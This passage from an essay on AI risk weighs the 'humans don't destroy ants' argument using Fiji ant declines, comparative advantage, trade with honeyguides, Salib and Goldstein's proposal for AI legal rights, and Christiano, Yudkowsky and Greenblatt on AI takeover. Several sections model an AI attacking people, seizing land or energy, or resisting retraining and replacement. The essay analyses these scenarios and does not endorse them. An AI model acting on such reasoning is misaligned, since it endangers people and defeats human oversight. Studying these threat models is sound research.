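The study included 88 ant species that live only in Fiji. The team found that 79% of them, or about 70 species, are in decline. The declines began after the first people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300 years. However, Beckwith writes in *Revealed* that species that are widespread in the Pacific and species that people introduced have generally increased, especially in disturbed lowlands.

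The best predictor of decline was how badly a species copes with habitat disturbance. Fiji's first settlers cut and burned forest to make fields, and many native ants need forest. In the 19th century, sandalwood traders connected the islands to world trade, and fire ants from Latin America came with them. Evan Economo, a senior scientist on the study, thinks introduced ants probably contributed to the declines. But the University of Maryland's *New Study Shows Island Ant Communities in Sharp Decline* reports that the researchers can't identify the exact cause.

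Biologists also have a long-standing theory that ants reaching an island gradually move into the forest, become specialists and grow rarer, whether or not people are there. This could account for some of the declines, but it doesn't explain well why so many species began to decline after people arrived, or why the losses sped up as trade and farming increased. A forest bee in Fiji, *Hylaeus navai*, has also declined, losing about 99% of its breeding population since European colonisation, or 82% on the most cautious analysis, according to *Genomics Reveal Population Crash and Range Contraction in Elusive Fijian Hylaeus Bees*.

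The Fiji case is much closer to what people who warn about AI have in mind than the anthill is. Farmers and traders harmed dozens of species without wanting to, and most of these people can't have known the species existed. In the terms used earlier, they were ignorant as much as indifferent. The main harm was a side effect of using the land, but traders also caused some of the harm by accidentally bringing in fire ants.

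The study doesn't show that people drove any of these species extinct. All 88 survived long enough for someone to collect them, but the study would miss any species that died out before collectors arrived. It also covers only 127 species, while *Revision and Microtomography of the Pheidole knowlesi Group* puts the number known from Fiji at 187. The missing species may well include some of the rarest.

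Fiji may have as many ants as ever, because introduced species have multiplied while native ones have declined. This is another reason to consider the loss of species separately from the total number of ants, since more fire ants would not replace a lost native species. Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026) describes one native species, *Philidris nagasau*, that plants and fertilises its own food plants under the bark of trees.

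Fiji may not be typical either. In OIST's *Island ant communities show signs of 'insect apocalypse'*, first author Cong Liu says that most recorded extinctions have been on islands, where species often have traits that make them sensitive to change. A species that lives across a continent has more places left when people clear one.

### Extinct ants, and ants that people tried to exterminate

There seems to be no reliable count of the ant species that people have driven extinct. People have logged most of the forest on Mauritius since settling there 400 years ago. *Invasions, DNA barcodes, and rapid biodiversity assessment using ants of Mauritius* reports that the nine known ant species unique to the island live only in the forest on its mountaintops. Many other such species may have disappeared with the lowland forest, but nobody collected the lowland ants in time to find out.

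Few people have looked for extinctions elsewhere. The Red List, the main international list of threatened species, includes only 141 of 14,578 living ant species and subspecies, or about 1%, according to AntWiki's *Conservation status*. IUCN, which runs the list, has a group of 14 ant specialists, whose report for 2023 names 29 species that they had assessed or were reviewing (IUCN, 2024). At 29 a year, assessing the rest would take about 500 years. A short list of extinct ants would therefore be poor evidence of how many have died out.

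On the mainland, ants often persist on land that people have changed, though with fewer species. *Ants of Mexico* reports large numbers of ants in both highly disturbed and undisturbed places, but more species in the undisturbed ones, which had 704 of the 1,104 known in the country. Fayle and Klimes note that forests generally have more ants than plantations. Clearing tropical land probably matters most, because tropical moist forests and savannas hold 61% of the world's ground-foraging ants on 38% of the land where ants live.

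People have also tried to exterminate particular ants, and they can do a lot of harm to ants just by moving other ants around. *Control of pest ants by pathogenic fungi* counts 147 ant species that have turned up outside their native range, four of which are on a list of the world's 100 worst invasive species. Bousseyroux (2018) found that sites in Tahiti invaded by one of those four, the little fire ant, had a third of the species diversity of neighbouring uninvaded sites. Other ants were among the animals that suffered most.

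The largest attempt to eradicate ants failed. In 1957 the United States Congress approved a campaign against imported fire ants in the South. For about two decades, aircraft spread insecticide over millions of acres, and it killed a good deal of other wildlife. By the end of the campaign, which the biologist E. O. Wilson called "the Vietnam of entomology", the fire ants occupied far more land than when it began.

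Eradication can work on a small, new infestation, but it often fails once the ants have spread. In 2001, officials in New Zealand destroyed a fire ant nest at Auckland Airport and searched the area until they were satisfied none remained. Fire ants also turned up in Brisbane that year, but over a much larger area, and Australia was still trying to get rid of them more than twenty years later. An overall failure rate wouldn't mean much, because it would combine single nests with infestations the size of a state.

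These campaigns weaken the objection that people have never tried to wipe out ants. Nobody has tried to kill all the ants, but people have tried very hard to kill all the fire ants in one region and failed. Ants survive partly because people mostly leave them alone and partly because people can't get rid of them. Only the first reason would be reassuring about an AI, since a superintelligence might not have our limitations.

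### What protects ants, and whether it protects people

Ants have the advantage of being many species. Scientists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies, and there may be as many again without names. They eat different things and live in different places, so a change that ruins one species may help another, as it did in Fiji. Humanity is a single species. If we match the three losses with their human equivalents, the objection looks much weaker:

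| Loss | What people have done to ants | Human equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A nest | Destroyed countless nests | A village or a town |
| A species | Probably caused many to decline, and perhaps driven some extinct | Humanity |
| All ants | Nothing close | All the great apes, including humans |

Ants are a biological family, as are the great apes, which include humans. The argument that "we haven't killed all the ants" therefore suggests only that some species of great ape would probably survive, not necessarily humans.

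A defender of the objection could reasonably reply that humans are unusually adaptable. People live in deserts, in the Arctic and in cities of twenty million, so they are more like the ants that spread across the Pacific than the ones confined to Fiji's mountain forests. This makes humans harder to drive extinct than a typical ant species. But fire ants did well in Fiji because lawns and cleared fields happened to suit them. People would do well on land that an AI had changed only if the result suited them, and there is no reason to assume that it would.

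Small bodies also help ants. A colony can live in a crack in the pavement and feed on crumbs, so ants survive when people build a city. A person needs about 2,000 calories a day, and most people now get them from farms that need fertiliser, fuel and large areas of good land. Wells's artilleryman planned to live in the drains like an ant, but he would still have needed food.

Ants also replace their losses quickly. A fire ant queen can lay more than a thousand eggs a day, and a new colony can produce new queens within about a year. Even the fastest-growing human populations have taken nearly twenty years to double. At that rate, people could recover from one disaster if they had a safe place to do it, but they would reproduce much too slowly to keep up with repeated losses.

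Many ants live in places that people have little use for, such as steep mountain forest, treetops and deep soil. If machines do best in space, as Stock thinks, the whole Earth could be a similar refuge for people. But if the AI wanted sunlight and minerals, the deserts and mountains where people might hide would be among the first places it used. People would also be easier to find than ants, since they are much bigger and need fields, fires and shelter.

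People also protect ants by accident, because both need breathable air, mild temperatures, fresh water and growing plants. Anyone who keeps the Earth habitable for people also keeps it habitable for most ants, and people can't poison every field and forest to kill the ants without poisoning themselves. An AI running on machines wouldn't need to breathe or eat, so it wouldn't have this reason to keep the Earth habitable.

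This is why the survival of ants is weak reassurance about the worst case. If machines' waste heat warmed the Earth by 50°C, as in the earlier calculation, it would harm ants more than all the farming and building in history. Having 15,000 varieties would help them little, because the warming would reach almost all of them at once. The 20 quadrillion ants alive today show that a species can dominate the Earth for thousands of years without wiping out ants, as long as it needs roughly the same conditions on Earth as they do.

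## Why people do not trade with ants, and whether AI would trade with us

Ants have survived alongside people without trading with them. When someone suggests that a powerful AI might trade with humanity instead of destroying it, a common answer is that people don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) thinks this answer is wrong about ants and misleading about AI. The answer implies that a strong enough party has no need to bargain, because it can do everything better itself and take whatever it lacks.

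### Grace's argument

Her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Ants could do work that people would gladly pay for, at prices on which the ants could live well.
2. People can't get most of that work by force.
3. The trade doesn't happen because people and ants can't communicate.
4. AI systems and people can communicate.
5. So the main reason people don't trade with ants would not stop an AI from trading with us.

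In support of the first premise, Grace lists about twenty jobs that ants could do. They could clear the insides of pipes, clean the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack, check for smoke inside a wall, or dig a tunnel for a pipe so that nobody had to dig up the lawn. Force would accomplish almost none of this, because someone who overpowers a colony gets only some dirt and a few mouthfuls of food. The simplest deal would involve no work. If people could tell the ants in a kitchen that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once, both sides would gain.

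Grace also estimates what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms a day, which costs around $3 if they are paid in sugar. She raises this to $5, since the ants would want more than they could get by foraging. She estimates how much they could carry from the weeks a colony of meat ants takes to strip a carcass. If a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot takes them three weeks, they move about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the cafeteria's crumbs weigh less than a bread roll, or about 50 grams. So a colony could keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

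The estimate is very rough. Grace took the ant's appetite from what she calls a random website, guessed the three weeks and the weight of the crumbs, and didn't check whether the colony that strips a bandicoot has close to a million ants. At $35 an hour, $5 pays for nearly nine minutes of a person's time, which may be enough to sweep a small floor, in which case the ants would save the cafeteria nothing. But she chose sweeping as a job in which ants have little advantage over people, and they should compare much better with someone hanging from a rope outside a skyscraper. The estimate still supports the first premise, which requires only that ants could plausibly do work worth the cost of their food.

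The third premise is easier to attack. An ant that learned English still couldn't inspect a foundation for rot, because it wouldn't know what a foundation is. Grace acknowledges that the obstacle may be more than a language barrier, since ants may lack the necessary concepts, as well as the memory and stable identity to keep a promise made five minutes ago. But if "communication" includes all that, a critic can say that the real obstacle is the ants' limited minds, and that our minds may be just as limited compared with a superintelligence's.

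Grace replies that two parties can trade without sharing all their concepts. Ants that understood only "Go over there and we won't kill you" could make a useful deal with us, and people can understand far more complicated offers. This is a good reply, because a person can buy insulin without knowing any biochemistry, and could sell something to an AI without knowing why the AI wanted it. A superintelligence might find it tedious to explain a job to a human, but people give instructions to dogs and small children when they have a reason to.

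Grace also concedes that AI systems will probably be able, at some point, to do everything people do, whereas ants can do many things that people can't. We would then be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to us. An AI might even want to trade with ants for longer than with people, since it could probably work out how to talk to them. But she sees no reason to think that AI will become very powerful and learn to do every human job at the same time, so people may keep some niche uses for a while.

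### Ants in orchards and birds that lead people to honey

People have used ants to protect crops for well over a thousand years. Weaver ants live in trees, where they make nests by sewing leaves together with silk from their larvae, and they attack most insects that land nearby. A Chinese book on southern plants, traditionally dated to AD 304, describes traders selling the nests to orange growers, who expected insects to ruin the fruit without the ants. Some scholars think the text is later, and Grace gives a date of about 400. Growers in China and Vietnam have also laid bamboo strips between trees so that the ants can cross, and some feed the ants when prey is scarce.

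This supports her first premise, because the growers paid for the ants' work, though the money went to the trader. It is hardly a trade with the ants, since neither side makes the other an offer. The ants guard the tree because they hunt there, and they would do so even if the farmer gave them nothing. They also bite the people who pick the fruit and protect some pests, such as scale insects, that feed them a sugary liquid. A farmer who could talk to the ants would presumably offer them sugar to give up the scale insects. So people can use ants without communicating, but only for what the ants already do, and communication would let the two sides agree on something new.

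People come closer to trading with the greater honeyguide, a wild African bird that knows where bees nest but can't safely open the nests. It calls to get a person's attention, then flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The person drives off the bees with smoke, cuts the nest open and takes the honey, and the bird eats the wax.

Honey-hunters of the Yao people in northern Mozambique summon honeyguide birds with a loud trill followed by a short grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds respond to this call in particular. They joined Yao hunters on experimental honey hunts and played recordings, at similar loudness, of the call, of hunters shouting arbitrary words, or of another bird. According to the University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016), nobody had trained the birds or forced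 them to take part.

With other sounds, the hunters had about a 33% chance of being led by a honeyguide and a 17% chance of finding a nest this way. The honey-hunting call raised these chances to about 66% and 54%. This means that about half of the guided hunts succeeded with the other sounds, and about four in five with the call. So the birds seem to have been more likely both to start guiding and to finish when they heard a signal that usually comes from people who open nests.

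The two species cooperate using one signal each and no contract, and either can fail to do its part. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, report that Yao hunters consistently leave some wax after a harvest, but give the bird nothing if they decide not to open the nest. The hunters believe that an unrewarded honeyguide will show them fewer nests in future and may lead them to a dangerous animal. In 2018, four of 108 guided hunts ended at an animal other than bees (three snakes and a dead mammal). This didn't happen more often after birds had gone unrewarded, and the researchers think the birds had probably misremembered where a nest was. That comparison used only 11 hunts, so it might have missed a modest effect.

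Many hunters elsewhere also suspect the birds of leading people to other animals on purpose. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 77 of 80 honey-hunters said they used honeyguides to find nests. Thirty of the 77 said a bird had led them to some other animal, and 27 of those thought it had meant to. Even if the birds don't punish anyone, the belief that they do may make hunters more likely to reward them.

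The honeyguide supports Grace's second premise better than any of her ant examples. A person could easily kill the bird, but that wouldn't reveal where the bees are. The hunters also give up little, because they mainly want the honey and the bird wants the wax. An AI might trade with people on similar terms if we knew or could do something it couldn't get by force, and if it could give us something it hardly needed in return.

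The partnership has already disappeared from many parts of Africa, according to the University of Cambridge. One likely reason is that people there can now buy sugar or keep bees in hives. The partnership could end without any conflict because people had an easier way to get something sweet and the birds had nothing else to offer them.

### How a slower worker can still be worth hiring

Economists have a more general reason to expect trade between unequal parties, called comparative advantage. Two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The gains depend on what each party gives up to make a product, and the stronger party usually gives up more.

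Suppose a human and an AI can both make two products, A and B.

| | A made in an hour | B made in an hour | Cost of making one B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 2 | Half an A |
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 A |

Suppose an AI is 100 times as productive as a human at making good A and 25 times as productive at making good B. In the time it takes to make one B, the AI could make two A, while the human could make only half of one. If they trade at one A per B, the human can spend an hour making 2 B and exchange them for 2 A, which is twice what the human could have made alone. The AI would have needed about two and a half minutes to make those 2 B itself. It can use that time to make 4 A and give the human 2 of them, which leaves it with 2 extra A.

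Any price between half an A and 2 A would leave both of them better off. At the price above, the human gains 1 A from each hour's trade and the AI gains 2 A. The AI's gain is small compared with the 100 A it makes in an hour.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein describe an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It might be better than people at repairing its own servers, but it couldn't use the same computing power to both steer repair robots and search for primes. So it might offer people something in exchange for the repairs, such as a vaccine formula that took it little effort to devise. Salib and Goldstein argue that such trade could continue even after AI is better than humans at every job. They also suggest that a more capable AI would generally gain more from it.

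That is true only if the AI improves unevenly. If it became ten times as good at making A and no better at making B, it would have to give up 20 A to make one B, so the human's 2 B would be worth 40 A to it instead of 4. But if it became ten times as good at both, it would still give up only 2 A to make one B, and the human's 2 B would still be worth 4 A. Meanwhile, the AI would probably have found much better uses for everything the human consumed.

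### When taking pays better than trading

Suppose the human lives on food from a plot of land, and the AI could use that land to make 3 units of A an hour. The AI then gains 2 units an hour by trading, but 3 by taking the land and letting the human starve. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because it compares trading only with leaving each other alone. In terms of the sparing condition, the AI gains less from trade than it gives up by sparing the human.

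The AI also has a third option. It could leave the human the land and take the 2 B without paying.

| What the AI does | Its gain per hour, compared with leaving the human alone |
|---|---|
| Trades at one A per B | 2 A |
| Takes the land, and the human starves | 3 A |
| Leaves the land and forces the human to work unpaid | 4 A, minus the cost of guarding the human |

Trade is therefore never the AI's best option, because taking the land yields more. Enslaving the human is best for the AI if guarding them uses less than 1 A an hour. Taking the land is best if guarding uses more than that, or if the land would yield more than 4 A. The table leaves out the losses from a fight, which could easily change this ranking if the human could resist or ruin the land first.

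The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland for each person. Solar panels on that much land might generate 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run about twenty of today's most powerful AI chips. An AI that needed the land for power would do better to cover it with panels than to grow food for people, unless each person was worth more to it than about twenty chips. This comparison matters only once the AI has run short of easier places to put panels, such as deserts.

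The economic historian Gregory Clark notes in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, because engines had taken over much of their work. The horses were as strong as ever. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which they could all have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Comparative advantage implies that a horse can still do useful work alongside lorries, but not that this work will cover its upkeep.

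Unlike horses, people can own property and vote. If human labour became nearly worthless, people who owned land and machines could live on rent and dividends, and governments could tax the new wealth to support everyone else. People could also retrain, at least for a time. Most of these advantages depend on property and law, so they help only while the stronger party respects both.

The theorem also assumes a fixed number of workers, but a company that owns an AI, or the AI itself, could make more copies. If running another copy cost only 1 A an hour and the copy made 50 B an hour, the 2 B a human makes in an hour would cost only 0.04 A. To compete, the human would have to accept less than 0.04 A for an hour's work. They could make 1 A in that hour on their own, so they would stop trading.

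Salib and Goldstein answer that something will always limit the number of copies, and that people's position depends on what it is. If the AI runs short of computer chips, people are in a good position, because they don't need those chips to live and any work they do frees some up. If it runs short of energy, people compete with it directly, and Salib and Goldstein write that it would be better off seizing the power supply and letting humans "starve in the dark". They hope that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, for instance with fusion reactors, and then be short of chips instead. This is possible, but chip factories also use land, water and energy, and every new chip adds to the demand for power.

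Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, works out a similar case in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, people may still do some jobs, but their wages approach the value of what the computing power needed to replace them could produce elsewhere. Labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

Restrepo's result doesn't necessarily mean that workers would be poor. If replacing a nurse took a great deal of computing power, and that computing power had valuable uses elsewhere, nurses could be well paid while earning a tiny share of an enormous economy. But their wages would depend on what computers can do, so the argument doesn't guarantee that nurses would earn enough to live on. The model also assumes that people trade and that nobody takes what the workers have.

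People have traded with a weaker group until they wanted its land. In the eighteenth century, the Cherokee and the Creek, in what is now the south-eastern United States, sold British traders large numbers of deerskins. The traders had good reason to keep the peace with people who could hunt deer far better than they could. By the 1820s deer were scarce and settlers wanted the land for cotton. In 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority in Cherokee territory, but six years later soldiers drove most of the Cherokee west anyway, and thousands of them died. The Cherokee could communicate well and by then had a written constitution and a newspaper, but they could not enforce their rights because the people who wanted the land controlled the army.

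### Being useful and being treated well

More than 20 billion chickens are alive at any moment, far more than any wild bird species, and nearly all of them are alive because people want their meat or eggs. Their usefulness has protected the species, but it has done very little for individual birds. Most chickens raised for meat live for about six weeks, and many laying hens spend their lives in cages. In most countries, hatcheries kill the male chicks of laying breeds at a day old because they don't lay eggs and grow too slowly to be worth raising for meat.

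A trade requires that each side can refuse, and that each agrees because it expects to end up better off. People feed and house chickens, but this isn't a trade. A chicken can't refuse, so its owner has no reason to offer it more than the minimum that keeps it productive. This is exploitation, and it can be very stable. It also lets the stronger party change the weaker one to suit itself. Chickens bred for meat now weigh about four times as much at eight weeks as those of the 1950s did, and many have trouble walking. Wells's artilleryman feared that the Martians would likewise breed people for their own purposes.

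Chickens show a problem with applying Grace's second premise to people. She is right that we can't force an ant to clean a pipe, but we get a great deal from chickens by force, and people have got a great deal from other people the same way. Slaveholders in the American South could talk to the people they enslaved, and they used language mostly to give orders and make threats. Communication makes trade possible, but it also makes forced labour more productive.

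People would have the most bargaining power over an AI in work that needs judgement and willingness, and that the AI couldn't check. An overseer can count the pounds of cotton someone picks and punish anyone who picks too little, but he can't easily tell whether a doctor is thinking as hard as she can about a diagnosis. Similarly, a honeyguide, a bird that leads people to bees' nests, could fly off if it didn't want to show anyone a nest. But a superintelligence should need this kind of work from us least, and it would probably be much better than any overseer at watching people.

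An AI that needed people would therefore keep humanity from going extinct, but that wouldn't guarantee anyone a decent life. As Soares pointed out about cows, the protection would end once the AI no longer needed us.

### Would legal rights for AI make peace pay?

Trade may be fragile because the stronger party can always take what it wants. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems legal rights to make taking less attractive before either side has a decisive advantage. Their proposal concerns AIs that plan ahead, have goals that conflict with ours, and are strong enough to threaten humanity but not certain to win. Under present law, a company would own such an AI and would want to switch it off or retrain it, so the AI would have a reason to resist before that happened.

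They model this as a game in which each side either attacks or leaves the other alone. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans do better by attacking, whatever the AI does. If the AI attacks, they get 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, they get 5,000 instead of 3,000. The same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have had 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

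To solve the problem, Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who damages it, all of which corporations already have. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because no court would be left to enforce the treaty after a successful attack. A law that merely forbade people to delete or mistreat AIs wouldn't solve it either. Salib and Goldstein think an AI would doubt that people would keep such a law, because it would burden them without benefiting them.

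An AI could then make ordinary deals, such as inventing a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could enforce each one. In the model, a completed deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000, but an attack ends the game while deals can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained more than 5,000, so peace is the better strategy for both.

Salib and Goldstein support this with studies of people. There is less violence between Hindus and Muslims today in Indian cities where the two groups have a long history of trade. In one experiment, Israelis who were able to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace talks. They also cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. But Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to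 war in 1914. All of this evidence also concerns humans, who could not copy themselves or permanently do without the other side's labour.

If an AI is impatient enough, no number of deals will make trade better than attacking. Salib and Goldstein add up the deals in their model as though neither side minds waiting, and are wrong to say that allowing for impatience would generally just mean that more deals were needed. If each deal is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, an endless series of deals is worth 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With a deal every day, trade can still be the better choice if future deals lose up to about 20% of their value a year. With a deal every month, they must lose less than about 0.7% a year. The same *d* can stand for the chance that the relationship breaks down before the next deal. An AI that expected to be replaced by a newer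 model within a year would have a good reason to attack now.

Peace isn't certain even when it would benefit both sides, because if each expects the other to attack, both still do best by attacking first. Suppose each thinks the other is equally likely to attack or to trade. Attacking then gives an average of 3,000, and trading gives half the value of lasting peace, so trading is better only if peace is worth more than 6,000. Salib and Goldstein accept that both outcomes remain possible. They see the law as a way for people to show that they intend to trade, which would make an AI less likely to attack out of fear.

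A more basic objection is that rights would make the AI stronger. It could use its earnings to buy computing power, influence or weapons, and attack once it no longer needed people. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded. A real AI would presumably keep what it had earned and might also seize what people had earned, so its decision would depend only on how much it expected to gain from future trade. That gain could be very small if the AI expected to replace human labour soon.

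Salib and Goldstein concede that giving AIs rights would not protect people from an AI powerful enough to win a war with almost no losses, and that an AI might use its rights to become that powerful. They would therefore deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely, forbid them to buy weapons, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Breaking these rules would bring severe penalties, which would be possible only because the AI would have property to lose. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, since that would hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

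They argue that in the worst case rights would only delay a war that would otherwise come at once. This assumes that an AI without rights would attack almost immediately. If people could keep it under control for several more years, giving it rights would sacrifice some of that control for a peace they already had. The duties have a related problem, because somebody has to enforce them. A court can fine an AI or seize its property only while people can still make it obey. The US Supreme Court ruled in favour of Cherokee sovereignty in 1832, but the ruling was not enforced and the Cherokee were forced off their land.

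## How little concern would be enough to spare the weaker party

If people had nothing to offer a superintelligence and no way to make it keep a bargain, their survival might depend on whether it cared about them at all. In Germany, a single ant nest can hold up a housing development, so Harris's remark that people destroy ants "without a qualm" to put up a building isn't always true.

### Moving an ants' nest

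Less than two years after the documentary with Musk's anthill remark came out, his car company Tesla had to plan for the ants on its own building site at Grünheide, near Berlin. The Local's *Bats, birds and ants evicted for new Tesla plant near Berlin* (2020) reported that workers had begun clearing 92 hectares of forest. According to German newspapers, they would dig out numerous ant colonies with shovels and small diggers and move them. Clean Energy Wire reported that Tesla also planned to relocate lizards and put up 400 birdhouses. Neither report confirms that anyone moved the nests.

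German law protects the wood ants that build large mounds in forests. MLUV Brandenburg's *Rote Waldameisen* (2006), a state ministry's leaflet for forest owners, explains that the 2005 version of the Federal Species Protection Ordinance gives special protection to every red wood ant species except one. Under the Federal Nature Conservation Act, people may not kill specially protected animals or destroy their nests. If a building project can't avoid a nest, the conservation authority can grant an exemption so that specialists can move it.

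Trained foresters or members of ant-protection societies do most of this work by hand, preferably in early spring. It can be a big job, since a colony of the most common wood ant in Brandenburg may have 5,000 queens and 5 million workers in a mound two metres high. A leaflet from the Bavarian town of Schwandorf recommends open woodland with no other wood ants and advises against north-facing slopes. The movers build sugar or bee food into the new nest and pour a ring of sugar around it.

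The main cost to a developer may be delay. In September 2025, an ant nest held up work on a planned Berlin district of 2,500 flats, according to BerlinBoxx's *Ameisennest blockiert Neubausiedlung* (2025). The developer had already had to relocate 993 sand lizards and asked to move the ants too. The local authority refused to allow this until at least March 2026, because it was too late in the year for the ants to settle elsewhere before winter. Even if moving the nest cost €10,000, that would be only €4 a flat, but months of delay on a project that size could cost far more.

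### Why some ants get help

The Brandenburg leaflet mostly gives practical reasons for protecting wood ants. They eat insects that damage trees, and one colony brought home up to 4,500 caterpillars of a single pest species in a day. When caterpillars strip a pine forest, the patches that stay green are often around wood ant nests. The ants also spread the seeds of more than 150 plants and are food for woodpeckers. The leaflet calls them perhaps the most fascinating insects in the forest, so sympathy probably plays some part too. In terms of the sparing condition, much of the protection comes from what people gain while the ants live, and only some of it from concern.

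The protection covers about a dozen of Germany's 111 ant species. These ants build mounds that walkers notice, they help foresters, and new roads have destroyed many of their nests along forest edges. Rarity doesn't explain the choice, because the list includes Brandenburg's most common wood ant and leaves out some unrelated ants that are nearly extinct in Germany. For the other species, the law only forbids killing them without reasonable cause, and building a house counts as one.

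The developer in Berlin would wait even if he didn't care about ants, because other people care about them and can punish him if he goes ahead. People couldn't punish a superintelligence stronger than everyone else, so unless another AI could restrain it, its own concern for people would have to be enough to make it spare them.

The German example refutes the claim that people always destroy ants without a qualm, and shows that a rich society will accept some cost and inconvenience for creatures that can't ask for anything. But it gives little reason to expect an AI to protect humans, since people chose to protect only a few kinds of ant, largely because those ants are useful.

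### Christiano's argument

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano also explains why an AI might have the slight preference for human survival that he thinks would be enough. He argues that most societies would spend far more than a trillionth of the world's income, about $100 a year, on preserving the environment, on not killing strangers they hardly care about, or even on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. An AI might similarly care a little about the civilisation that made it. Christiano expects minds to form preferences in messy ways, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident an AI wouldn't care at all. He could accept a 50% chance that it would care a little, but not a chance as low as 10%.

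His comparison shows that intelligent beings can have many weak concerns at once, but all his examples are human. People evolved in groups where it often helped to be kind and to be known for it, and it is uncertain whether anything in an AI's training would have a similar effect.

Christiano also suggests that the AI might have a selfish reason to be kind. Suppose people somewhere could simulate AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and could reward the ones that spared their humans. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation might spare people to get the reward. Soares says that arguments of this kind have looked like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he has examined them closely.

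### The price of sunlight and the price of waiting

One thing an AI would give up by sparing the Earth is sunlight. From the Sun, the Earth looks like a disc with an area of π*R*², where *R* is the Earth's radius. At the Earth's distance *d*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The share that reaches the Earth is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = *R*² / 4*d*².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky compares asking for this share to asking Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury goods company, for $77 of his $170 billion.

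People could survive on much less if the AI kept them in shelters. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. The table extends his comparison.

| What the AI leaves for people | Share of the Sun's output | The same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| As much energy as humanity now uses | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About 1 cent |
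| Enough to run eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | About 0.04 cents |

The last row leaves out the energy lost in producing food, which could easily multiply the amount by ten or more.

If the AI wanted to settle other galaxies, it would probably lose more by waiting than by giving up sunlight. A spacecraft that left today at close to the speed of light could reach places that are now up to about 16 billion light years away. The expansion of the universe carries everything farther away out of reach. Each year's delay brings this limit about one light year closer. The volume within reach shrinks proportionally three times as fast as the distance, or by about 0.2 billionths a year. By waiting a month, the AI would therefore lose about 0.015 billionths of everything it could ever reach, which is within the range that Christiano guessed.

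In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial growth by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. The AI could build at full speed until it was able to make shelters, then pause while it moved people into them. Leaving the Earth itself intact would take longer, but he still expects the AI would give up less than a billionth of its eventual resources.

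### Why being rich doesn't make anyone generous

Yudkowsky's essay is a reply to people who think superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. He points out that the billionaire Bernard Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily spare it. Arnault would have to want to, and his wealth is very little evidence that he does. An AI that didn't care about people would likewise have a little less for its own purposes if it left a gap in its solar collectors for the Earth.

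This is a good reply to the argument it addresses, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who argues that the AI might want to spare us. Yudkowsky says his analogy is narrow. He agrees that an AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so with a small share of its resources, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to make it want that.

Arnault's giving shows what they disagree about. In 2019, after a fire at Notre-Dame, his family and his company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral, which he valued. That was millions of times more than $77. Very rich people give away much more than a billionth of their wealth, as Christiano would expect, but most strangers who write to them get nothing. Whether an AI would treat humans more like the cathedral or the strangers depends on what it values.

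Some people hope to avoid the problem with an easygoing AI that uses a few gigawatts and doesn't seek more. Yudkowsky replies that a company would consider such an AI a failure and build a more ambitious one. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that wasn't lazy, just as a lazy person might like a hard-working servant. These points are plausible, but an AI can work hard and still have limits on what it will do to others, just as many ambitious people would refuse to kill a neighbour for a larger garden.

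### A share or a fixed amount

A reader of Greenblatt's post found a gap in the argument that an AI with slight concern for people would spare them because doing so would take only a tiny share of its resources. If the AI could reach a billion galaxies, a billionth of its resources would be a whole galaxy, and it might prefer the galaxy to the people. The reader compared this to someone who likes apples a little and peaches much more. That person won't necessarily make one fruit in a hundred an apple, and may buy only peaches.

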